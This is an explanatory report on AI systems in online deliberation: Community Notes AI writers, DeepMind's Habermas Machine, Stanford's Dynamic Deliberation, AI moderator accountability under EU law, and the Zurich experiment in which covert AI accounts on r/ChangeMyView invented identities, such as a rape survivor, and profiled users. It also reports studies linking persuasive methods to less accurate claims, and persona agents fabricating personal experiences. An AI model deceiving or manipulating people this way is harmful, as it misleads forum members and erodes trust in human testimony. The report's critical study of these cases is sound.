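*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme, describes how an AI writer qualifies. Software checks the writer's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. Another model checks whether enough of the notes address the post's claim without adding opinion.

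After that, the writer's daily quota depends on human ratings. X subtracts the writer's unhelpful notes from its helpful ones and divides by the total, leaving out unresolved notes that few people have rated. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. X labels the notes as AI-generated when volunteers rate them.

X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026. Its notes received only 22% of volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers began contributing. On 42% of the posts with a published note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need for an alternative, but some may have stopped writing notes because AI writers were faster.

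Outside evaluations are also favourable, with qualifications. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of notes written by AI and 8.9% of those written by humans between September 2025 and March 2026. The difference is partly due to which posts each group wrote about, since AI writers choose from posts users have already flagged.

Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, but the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. In a model of individual ratings, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a 100-point scale, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. On average, all three groups therefore found the AI notes at least as acceptable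 as the human ones.

Human raters still make the final decision, but they can only choose among the notes that get written. In an early count reported by Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of visible notes each day. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of them, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. If a few systems share a blind spot, a whole subject could now go uncorrected. The quota also gives developers a reason to avoid posts on which the two sides rarely agree, which may be where corrections matter most.

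### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes chooses among texts that individual contributors propose. The Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind, drafts a position for the whole group. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his theory of public reasoning. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. About five people each write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
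2. An LLM drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election.
5. The participants rank the leading candidates themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements using the criticisms. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

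The simulated election can favour a compromise that few people rank first. Suppose the options are closing Mill Street, leaving it open, and closing it only on Sundays. The model predicts that, of five residents, two rank full closure first, two rank leaving it open first, and all four rank Sunday closure second, while the fifth ranks Sunday closure first. Sunday closure beats each of the other options by three to two in a head-to-head comparison, so it wins with only one first preference.

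In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as the mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the system's. Participants preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result shows only that the system can do better than motivated amateurs. The comparison also left out the criticism stage.

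Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points, or roughly one person changing sides in every five groups. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

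Converging opinions are also an uncertain sign of good discussion. In the two large online polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, people who only answered surveys converged consistently, while those who deliberated converged on some issues and diverged on others.

Minority opinions got a fair share of the group statements, but minority members may not have had an equal chance of persuading others. Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. Participants' own opinions still tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the statements caused this shift.

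The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe several remaining problems in a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* The model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would make the simulated election unfair to them. Participants could also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement their way. The researchers propose showing people the predicted rankings so they can correct them. All the experiments were low-stakes, so they cannot show how people would behave if the council were to act on the result.

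*Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) relays a newspaper report in which Habermas objected to the use of his name for promotion and argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind responded that it did not intend to use his name in future.

### Dynamic Deliberation

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never talked to each other. In Dynamic Deliberation, the Stanford system, participants discuss the issue with each other in rounds. Between rounds, the AI drafts statements for them to vote on and proposes a new focus that could refine and extend whatever agreement is emerging.

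In the experiment reported in *Beyond Moderation*, participants preferred the conversations and outcomes that had this help, and the conversations were more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views, which is promising because one might expect them to resist a search for consensus. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* describes plans to use the platform in Washington, where the city government wants to know how residents feel about technology.

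However, focusing on the most popular idea can take time away from the main dispute. If most people in the Mill Street discussion like the idea of closing the street on Sundays, the second round will be about that idea. Residents may work out a good plan for deliveries and parking but spend less time on whether weekday traffic is dangerous, which was the reason for Mara's proposal. A forum could reserve every other round for the question that divides participants most.

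### Whether a shared statement can be empty

Mara and Joel could both endorse the statement "Mill Street should be safe for everyone and good for business", but the council would learn nothing from it. A system that maximises endorsement may favour vague statements like this, because each specific commitment gives somebody a reason to object.

AI-written statements can avoid vagueness. Outside raters judged the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. But those statements came from small groups, and the 2026 follow-up warns that larger ones might produce "short, bland statements". It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages that anyone can inspect. Nobody has shown that this preserves the substance of what each table agreed on. A simple test for a group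 of any size is to ask both sides what the statement rules out. They have agreed only on the wording if supporters and opponents of closing the street each think the statement backs them.

Even a precise statement may lack part of what makes an agreement valuable, which is that people have given each other reasons and answered each other's objections. In the Habermas Machine, Joel's customer count might appear in the final statement, but Mara could not ask him how he counted, and he would never learn that his count had changed her mind.

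Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that such isolated exchanges are not deliberation. He notes that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other, and warns of an "illusion of consensus". Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions the nature of the agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he argues that Habermas never held that discussion should be steered towards consensus as its goal.

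These criticisms matter most where people will have to live with the decision and keep dealing with each other. If the Sunday closure goes badly, neighbours who only approved a text will have to start again rather than renegotiate, because they don't know why the others accepted it. The criticisms matter less in groups of thousands, where people cannot all question one another and the alternative is no exchange at all.

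Tessler and colleagues reply that the statements are non-binding proposals for people to criticise, amend or reject. A statement could also set out where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would give the next discussion an agenda. Their reply answers the objection if discussion continues, but not if the council takes the statement as the town's decision. The Habermas Machine experiments stopped after one round of criticism, so they don't show whether people argue better afterwards. Dynamic Deliberation is closer to the process they describe because participants go back to talking after each vote.

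Other tools show disagreement instead of looking for one shared position. Pol.is, a platform on which people vote on each other's short statements, groups participants by how they voted and shows where the groups differ, as *Habermolt* (2026) explains. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method that produces a set of statements. For example, with 100 residents and four statements, it finds a statement that 25 residents strongly support, sets those residents aside, and repeats this for the rest. A council would then see four positions, each representing about a quarter of the group.

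Whichever format a forum chooses, real members need to vote on the result. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups reached agreement more often than the people they imitated, so organisers who save time by having LLMs play the participants could overestimate agreement. A forum can publish each summary with the votes from both sides and links to the comments it is based on, and leave the thread open so that anyone who feels misrepresented can object.

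## AI systems that take part in the argument

An AI participant joins the argument itself, unlike a system that only drafts a note or a group statement. Other members reply to it, vote on its comments and may change their minds because of it, sometimes without knowing it is an AI, as happened for four months on ChangeMyView.

### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with CMV's members. They described the method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract that they circulated anonymously.

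Software excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Each remaining post was randomly assigned to one of three conditions, which differed in the material available to the LLM. The system then wrote 16 replies, and an LLM judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before an account posted it, typically after a delay of about 15 minutes.

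| Condition | Basis for the reply | Comments that won a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM inferred from their last 100 posts and comments | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, using a model trained on CMV comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
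| Human commenters | | 3% | 2–3% |

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

Many of the comments used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In an argument about immigration, an account made up a Hispanic wife and the immigration history of her Salvadoran parents. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a prompt prepared for the study that told the model not to lie about facts and real events but allowed it to "make up a persona" with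 past experiences. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for inferring personal traits falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

According to the abstract, no CMV user raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But Reddit's own systems shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' initial 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from other members (Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The other 13 stayed active. Members learned about the accounts only because the researchers told the moderators after collecting their data, and the moderators announced it on 26 April 2025.

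### What the comparison with people shows

The AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones, but the human rate is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post. It includes people who wrote one hurried line or only asked a clarifying question, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers therefore also ranked their conditions against individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, which gives stronger evidence. The personalised condition did better than 99% of these members, and better than 98% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

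The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. If people tend to delete a post when nobody has persuaded them, the AI comments were less successful than the remaining posts suggest. But even if we divide the 137 deltas by all 1,061 posts, the rate is about 13%, far above the human average.

A harder problem is that the AI accounts could lie about who they were. Willison points out that the experiment may show that invented personal stories are more persuasive than the truth, whether a person or a machine writes them. Some human commenters on CMV surely lie too, but most probably don't claim whatever identity suits the thread. A fourth condition that forbade invented experiences would have separated the effect of lying from the effect of AI authorship. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded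 by a person*, add that the researchers did not control for other bots and trolls on the forum.

The experiment shows that covert AI accounts, allowed to invent personal histories, could win deltas at a rate that few members matched. The models they used are now old. The experiment doesn't show that the models reasoned better than people, or that they would have persuaded anyone if they had been labelled as AI. It also gives little reason to think that profiling helped, since the personalised comments did only about one percentage point better than the generic ones.

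### The moderators' complaint and the researchers' defence

At the time, CMV's rules banned bots and required members to disclose any use of AI, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They filed an ethics complaint with the university and asked it to prevent the study's publication, arguing that publication would encourage others to experiment on communities without consent. They also objected to the profiling and to the invented identities, which they said broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

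CMV's moderators are not hostile to research. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes one who pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in, and who distinguished between observing members' data and manipulating members. Logan MacGregor, another moderator, told Ho that he had left most other social media because of its hostility before joining CMV. He said the experiment made him feel violated, but he thought the researchers meant well.

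The researchers admitted that they had broken the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. Earlier experiments on AI persuasion had often used paid participants in artificial settings. They said people who have consented to such a study can't show how members behave when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them, which is the situation a malicious operator would exploit. They also called their 10 to 15 comments a day negligible on a forum that receives about 7,000.

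The argument about malicious operators has some force. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of CMV data, which is safer, but such a test cannot show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. The argument about volume is much weaker, because each comment was aimed at a particular person who had asked for honest challenges. The need for secrecy doesn't explain why the AI posed as a rape survivor, since the researchers could have concealed the AI without inventing any experiences.

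Researchers can run experiments in live forums without bypassing moderators. Matias tested the notice on r/science with its moderators' help. He, Sarah Gilbert and Michael Zimmer also wrote a statement on the Zurich case, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. They call the Zurich experiment unethical but, as the title suggests, want field experiments to continue.

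### Reddit, the university and the unpublished paper

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced that Reddit would make formal legal demands of the university and the researchers. A spokesperson said Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure and had since improved its detection tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The affair also contributed to Reddit's later decision to check whether accounts belong to humans.

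According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study. But the university said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice was not binding.

The university responded to the moderators' complaint by formally warning the lead researcher. It said it had no power to block publication, and that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate because the findings were important and the risks minimal. After the case became public, the university announced an investigation. Its ethics committee said it would review such projects more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on their platforms.

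The researchers at first defended every decision. They later offered a full apology, decided not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data. The abstract is therefore the main record of the findings, and outsiders cannot check its figures against a full paper.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Larger experiments with volunteers give a better idea of what makes an AI system persuasive. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 LLMs. The participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

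A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions about 9 points more than a control condition did, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained. Giving the models personal information about participants added 0.4 points on average, which is consistent with the tiny benefit of profiling on r/ChangeMyView.

Other methods helped more. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best of eight prompting strategies, adding 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change a participant's mind most. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points for open-source models, whose average effect had been 7.3. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference, which may help explain why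 the Zurich model trained on prize-winning comments did worse than the generic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models had made. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is a serious problem for a forum that rewards persuasion, because a developer who selected an AI participant's comments by their chance of winning deltas might also get more false claims.

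These participants talked to the model alone, whereas in a public thread other members can correct false claims. But an LLM can in a few seconds write a comment with a dozen statistics about pedestrian streets, and Joel might need an evening to find out which are wrong.

### Moving people towards the middle

The same persuasive ability could bring opponents closer together. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) gave GPT-4o fact-checked arguments and told it to move people towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In his first experiment, 811 Americans discussed their country's support for Ukraine with a chatbot for up to six minutes. The chatbot reduced polarisation, measured by how far people were from the midpoint, by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot. A significant effect remained a month later.

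The size of this effect depends on an unusual control group. Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion. It may have hardened some people's views, which would make the other chatbot look more effective than it was.

The second experiment, with 838 people, compared three ways of changing people's opinions about immigration: a chatbot, a human with opposing views who could earn a $1 bonus for success, and a written list of the same arguments. Each reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. People enjoyed the chatbot more, but enjoyment did not predict whether they changed their minds. None of the methods significantly affected how much money people gave to someone with a different opinion.

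This experiment had no untreated group. Walter excluded everyone who began at the midpoint, and people near the ends of the scale had little room to move further out, so careless or wavering answers could have shifted the average towards the midpoint without any persuasion. This may account for part of the 10-point change. The comparison between the three methods doesn't have this weakness, and it suggests that a forum could pin a good list of arguments instead of admitting an AI participant. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation clearly beat a short written message, and their much larger samples could detect differences that Walter's might miss.

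The goal of moving people towards the midpoint is also open to question. In the first experiment, the midpoint was to keep support for Ukraine at its current level, which is itself a policy with supporters and opponents. Similarly, if an AI participant pushed everyone in the Mill Street thread towards closing the street on Sundays, it would be campaigning for Sunday closure. A moderate position can be wrong, and members who hold a strong view for good reasons gain nothing by moving away from it.

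### People and AI agents in the same discussion

An AI participant may also affect how people talk to each other. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with 221 American marketing students in nine discussion threads over four days. Three threads had only human participants, three included generic AI agents, and three included agents with personas based on the writing styles of real Reddit users. After every two human comments, one agent had a chance to reply.

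| | Humans only | Generic AI | Persona AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who received no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Participants who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Replies to other people, per participant | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Similarity between human comments | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Far fewer participants went unanswered, but mostly because the software answered them. Those who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and nobody in the human-only threads got one that fast. But people posted again about as often in all three settings, so it is doubtful how much the quick replies achieved. Participants in the generic AI threads replied less to each other but felt more heard, at 5.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 in the other two settings.

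The similarity score is the average similarity in meaning between every pair of comments in a thread, so a lower score means more varied comments. The fall from 0.40 to about 0.30 suggests that AI agents prompted people to raise a wider range of ideas. This evidence is tentative because each setting had only three threads.

The agents' comments were much less varied than people's. In simulations by the same researchers, GPT-5.2 continued 120 Reddit discussions. Its comments had an average similarity of 0.541 without personas and 0.458 with them, while the human comments in those discussions scored 0.225. The AI comments were also more positive and less toxic. In the student threads, where AI agents wrote about a third of the comments, people's comments still became more varied. If agents wrote most of a thread, the similarity of their comments could outweigh this benefit.

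None of these discussions was contentious. The students talked about Thanksgiving memories, and the simulations covered entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. Some of the Thanksgiving threads drifted to films and other holidays, which may make a conversation richer. In the Mill Street thread, the same drift might bring back the complaints about bin collections and leave Joel's evidence unanswered.

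The students, unlike CMV's members, knew from the consent form that AI agents might take part, although individual comments carried no labels. This shows that researchers can obtain consent without revealing which comments come from AI. It doesn't fully answer the Zurich researchers, because the warning seems to have made people suspicious. In the threads with no AI, 61% of those who completed the questionnaire thought that someone was an AI, almost as many as in the threads with agents.

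Like the Zurich accounts, the persona agents invented personal experiences, in this case of a holiday, and they wrote 94% of their comments in the first person. This did little harm among students who had agreed to take part. In an argument about policing or abortion, the same habit would add false testimony to the discussion.

### When every comment is suspect

Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PEERPEN*, use the term "authorship spillover" for the way possible AI use in some messages can cast doubt on all of them, including those people wrote without AI. Fifteen participants tried an AI writing tool on real posts from forums where people support each other through mental health problems, and then gave interviews. They expected that if the tool became common, readers would start to doubt unassisted replies as well. The researchers did not measure whether this happens.

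The suspicion in the human-only student threads looks like an example of it, though the consent form had given those students a reason for suspicion. The damage could last longer on CMV. After the Zurich experiment became public, Gilbert asked in a post that Retraction Watch quotes, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" Peer support depends on the feeling that another person cared enough to write, and although CMV depends more on arguments, its members also spend time replying to opponents because they believe those opponents are people.

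Labels on individual comments can reduce the spillover. Suppose AI systems write ten of every 100 comments in a forum and readers can't tell which. Readers then have to assume that each comment has a 10% chance of being AI-written. If eight of the ten are labeled, only two of the remaining 92 comments are AI-written, and the chance for each falls to about 2%. This mainly benefits the people whose own comments no longer look doubtful. A general warning that AI may be present, like the one the students received, increases the spillover because it applies to everyone.

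Labelling AI comments has two drawbacks. Chakraborty and colleagues cite work by Schilke and Reimann (2025) showing that disclosing AI use can reduce trust, which gives people who use AI a reason to hide it. Labels can also help accounts that break the labelling rule, since readers may assume a person wrote any unlabelled comment. Forums have only weak tools for catching such accounts.

The loss of trust is sometimes desirable, as when a label leads readers to discount an AI system's story about its childhood. It is harmful when they dismiss a sound argument or a comment by someone who used AI only to translate. Labels could therefore distinguish people who had help with wording from accounts that no person writes for. A labeled AI participant can still be useful, since disclosure did not weaken the effect of the bot that introduced missing arguments.

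### An opponent with nothing at stake

Labeling an AI participant lets readers know what they are dealing with, but it doesn't give the AI a stake in the outcome. Suppose an account called Dana joins the Mill Street thread and writes that she runs a café there and lost a third of her trade when roadworks closed the street last year. If Dana is an AI system, Mara might give up a good proposal out of concern for a business that doesn't exist.

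Some arguments are as good as their reasons, whoever makes them. If a labelled AI participant points out that two weeks is a short time to count customers, Joel and Mara can judge the point for themselves. But much of what people say in a contentious discussion is testimony about their own lives, and its value depends on who is speaking. One person with many accounts can also make a view look more popular than it is.

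An AI participant can't be persuaded in the way that a neighbour can. An LLM can write that it has changed its mind, but it will defend its old position again in the next thread if instructed to. Persuading it changes no votes and does not improve relations between neighbours. How much this matters depends on the AI participant's role. Reddit's r/ChangeMyView requires posters, but not commenters, to be open to changing their view, so a labelled system that answers someone's post does little damage to the exchange. A system that posts a view and invites people to change it wastes their time, unless they want practice or are writing for other readers.

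An AI participant can also outlast people by answering every comment all night, while Joel has perhaps an hour after he closes the shop. In a long argument, the side that keeps replying can seem to have won because the others have stopped. The Zurich accounts posted only 10 to 15 comments a day, but the researchers could have posted far more. A limit on comments has to cover all the accounts an operator runs, since the operator could otherwise get around it by opening more.

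A narrow role could avoid much of this. A forum could allow one labelled AI account per thread and restrict it to arguments that nobody else has made. The account would link to a source for each factual claim, never describe personal experiences, and stop after one follow-up unless a member asked it a question. It could not vote or award deltas. These limits would address false testimony, inflated numbers and endless replies. They would not restore the chance to win over an opponent, so the AI would also have to leave enough room for members to argue with each other.

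It is uncertain whether such an account would improve a heated thread. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest testing openly disclosed AI participation in a live discussion next. A forum could run this test by adding the account to randomly chosen threads, with its members' agreement. The number of replies between people would be a better measure of success than the number of people who received any reply, because the software can raise the second number by posting replies itself. The label should also name whoever runs the account, so members know whom to ask when it gets something wrong.

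## Who answers for an AI moderator's decisions

When an AI moderator mistakes Joel's customer count for an attack on cyclists, at least three parties have contributed to the mistake. Volunteers wrote the rule and turned on its enforcement, the platform built the system, and a developer, perhaps a separate company, trained the model. Each can truthfully tell Joel that somebody else is partly responsible.

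### Six parts of accountability

Accountability means that someone has to explain a decision, can correct it, and bears a cost if such decisions keep going wrong. For an AI moderator it has six parts: a rule that members could have known, a stated reason, a record, an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision, an outside check, and a consequence for whoever deployed the system. On a site like Reddit, the four parties typically have these powers:

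| | Members | Volunteer moderators | Platform | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Read it and ask for changes | Write it | Sets sitewide policy and the instructions around the rule | Trains the habits that affect how the model reads it |
| Reason | See it for their own removals | See it and can correct it | Decides what the system must explain | Can improve the explanations |
| Record | See what moderators publish | See their community's log | Sees every log and model version | Sees decisions only if the platform shares them |
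| Appeal | Can appeal | Can restore the comment | Can overrule the moderators | Has no role |
| Outside check | Can examine public logs | Can invite an auditor | Can open its data to researchers | Can let outsiders test the model |
| Consequence | Can leave | Can switch the system off, or lose their position | Can replace the model, and answers to regulators | Can retrain the model, or lose a customer |

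The people who know the community best have little control over the model. Joel's moderators can restore his comment within a minute, but they may not be able to see the instruction that caused the error. The developer who could correct the model's tendency to classify complaints about bicycles as hostile may never hear about his case.

An LLM can easily give a reason for its verdict, but that reason needs checking because it may not reflect what led to the verdict. Joel's appeal should go to a person, because the same model reviewing the comment with the same instructions may well repeat the error.

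### Whether a model should only assist

One argument for keeping AI moderators in an assisting role is that a model cannot bear responsibility. On this view, anyone who silences a member must give that member a reason and be accountable for the decision. A human moderator can admit a mistake, apologise, and lose the community's trust, whereas a model can write an apology but has no standing in the community to lose. Only a person, therefore, should decide to remove a comment.

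The person or company that deployed an AI moderator can answer for its decisions. AutoModerator can't apologise for a bad filter, and members have long blamed the moderators who set it up. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) take a similar view of AI in general, describing a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even if they have no technical control over how it operates.

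This reply works only if the deployer can prevent the errors. A moderator whose keyword filter blocks "entrenched" can find the faulty pattern and fix it. A moderator who uses an LLM can reword the rule but cannot be sure the new wording will help, and the developer may change the model the following week. Volunteers would then take the blame for faults that only the platform or the developer could correct.

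Keeping a human in charge does not guarantee responsibility either. A volunteer who approves several hundred suggested removals in an evening has formally made each decision but may have thought about very few of them. The platform can then blame the volunteer, which does not restore Joel's comment.

The argument therefore supports allowing automated removal, but only if a named person will hear appeals and can reverse the model's decisions, and if whoever controls the model also answers for its faults. A forum can fairly easily meet these conditions for spam. They are much harder to meet for accusations of trolling, where members are most likely to want a person to hear them out, so a model should only assist with those.

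### What members count as good governance

Members' opinions give some idea of which arrangements they would accept. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 subreddits between April 2018 and December 2023. They used language models to classify the rules and to judge the tone of 3.8 million posts and comments about how communities were run. In the average community, 11% of these were positive, 57% neutral and 32% negative.

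After adjusting for size and topic, the researchers found that positive remarks about moderators were 1.83 percentage points more common in communities with rules about who may participate, about a sixth above the average community's level. Only 21% of communities had such rules. Members also spoke better of their moderators where rules covered the format of posts, tags, advertising or how members engage with each other. Remarks were more favourable where rules prescribed behaviour and more negative where they prohibited it.

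These are associations, and members may like communities that are well run in other ways. Rules about participation are also harder to assess because anyone they keep out cannot complain inside the community. Moderators may also remove criticism of themselves. The researchers consider this an unlikely source of bias because remarks about governance make up less than 1% of removed content. But such remarks are rare, so moderators could still be removing a large share of them.

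Leibmann and colleagues also examined 6,645 occasions when a community added a rule. Positive remarks rose by 0.61 percentage points and negative ones fell by 0.77, but the improvement disappeared after about six months. The researchers suspect that members were responding partly to a sign that moderators were paying attention. If so, unless moderators keep explaining changes and answering complaints, a forum that hands enforcement to an AI system could lose goodwill even if the system applies the rules well.

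### Juries of users

A forum could also let members judge cases. Micek and Solovey (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, had American liberals and conservatives read feeds of political posts for two weeks. Reddit's appointed moderators had decided what stayed in some feeds, and juries of other participants had decided for the rest.

The choice of system had no significant effect on participants' ideology or on their feelings about the other party. Readers of the jury-moderated feeds became slightly more willing to mix socially with political opponents, while readers of the other feeds became slightly less willing. This difference appeared on only one of three measures of polarisation, so it could be due to chance. Readers had similar opinions of the content in both kinds of feed.

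Jurors from both sides thought the process was fair and gave weight to each juror's voice, but conservative jurors considered it a less legitimate use of a platform's power than liberal jurors did. A forum can't assume that a jury will settle doubts about bias, especially if one side already distrusts the people who run the site. The study also measured the opinions of jurors and readers, not of people whose posts a jury had removed.

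Juries are too slow to judge every comment, but they could hear appeals against an AI moderator's decisions. In the Mill Street thread, a jury with equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the closure could decide whether Joel's comment attacked anyone. Its verdict would also show the moderators whether members interpret the civility rule the way the model applies it.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

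The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turns several parts of accountability into legal duties for companies:

- Article 14 requires their terms to describe how they moderate, including any use of algorithms and human review.
- Article 17 requires a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or demote content or suspend an account.
- Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform cannot rely on automation alone.
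- Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified settlement body outside the courts.
- Article 40 lets approved researchers request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so that they can study risks to society.

Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter of his book on the DSA, that a statement of reasons must give the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge it. It must also disclose any relevant use of automation, so Joel should learn that a model was involved. The company may automate the statement, and it can skip it for deceptive bulk advertising or when it has no electronic contact details for the author.

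Article 17 applies even to the smallest hosting businesses, but micro and small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21. A small firm that runs a town forum would have to give Joel a reason for its decision, but it would not have to run a formal complaints system.

Critics of the DSA argue that its appeal procedures will achieve little because so few people appeal. Husovec (2024), in *Content Moderation*, replies that users had little reason to appeal when their only credible remedy was going to court, and that civil society groups can now help them. He accepts that individual appeals cannot correct an uneven distribution of errors, such as one caused by a classifier's bias against a dialect. To address that, he proposes relying on collective action and the largest platforms' duties to reduce risks.

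### How far the Act reaches volunteers

The DSA defines content moderation as an activity of "providers of intermediary services", meaning companies such as Reddit. A volunteer who removes a comment is not a provider and probably has no duty of their own to issue a statement of reasons.

It is less clear whether Reddit owes Joel a statement for a volunteer's decision. Article 17 covers restrictions a company imposes because content is illegal or breaks the company's terms. A volunteer who enforces a subreddit's own rule against jokes may be acting for neither reason. Husovec describes social media as a mixed system in which companies and users both make and enforce rules, which fits with distinguishing a volunteer's decisions from the company's. But Reddit provides the removal tools and can overturn a volunteer's decision, which supports making the company answer for it.

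AI enforcement strengthens the case for holding the company responsible. When Rules Hub removes a post, a volunteer has chosen the rule and the penalty, but Reddit's software has classified the post as breaking that rule. The DSA's definition explicitly includes automated activities. Reddit would find it harder to describe such a removal as the community's decision, although the Act's wording does not settle the question.

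### Disclosure under the AI Act

Another EU law, the AI Act, sets out in Article 50 when people must be told that they are dealing with AI. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, left that date in place, as the law firm COBALT explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postponed other parts of the AI Act but changed only one deadline within Article 50. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That deadline has passed, so all of Article 50 now applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

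The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they suggest how Article 50 applies to a forum:

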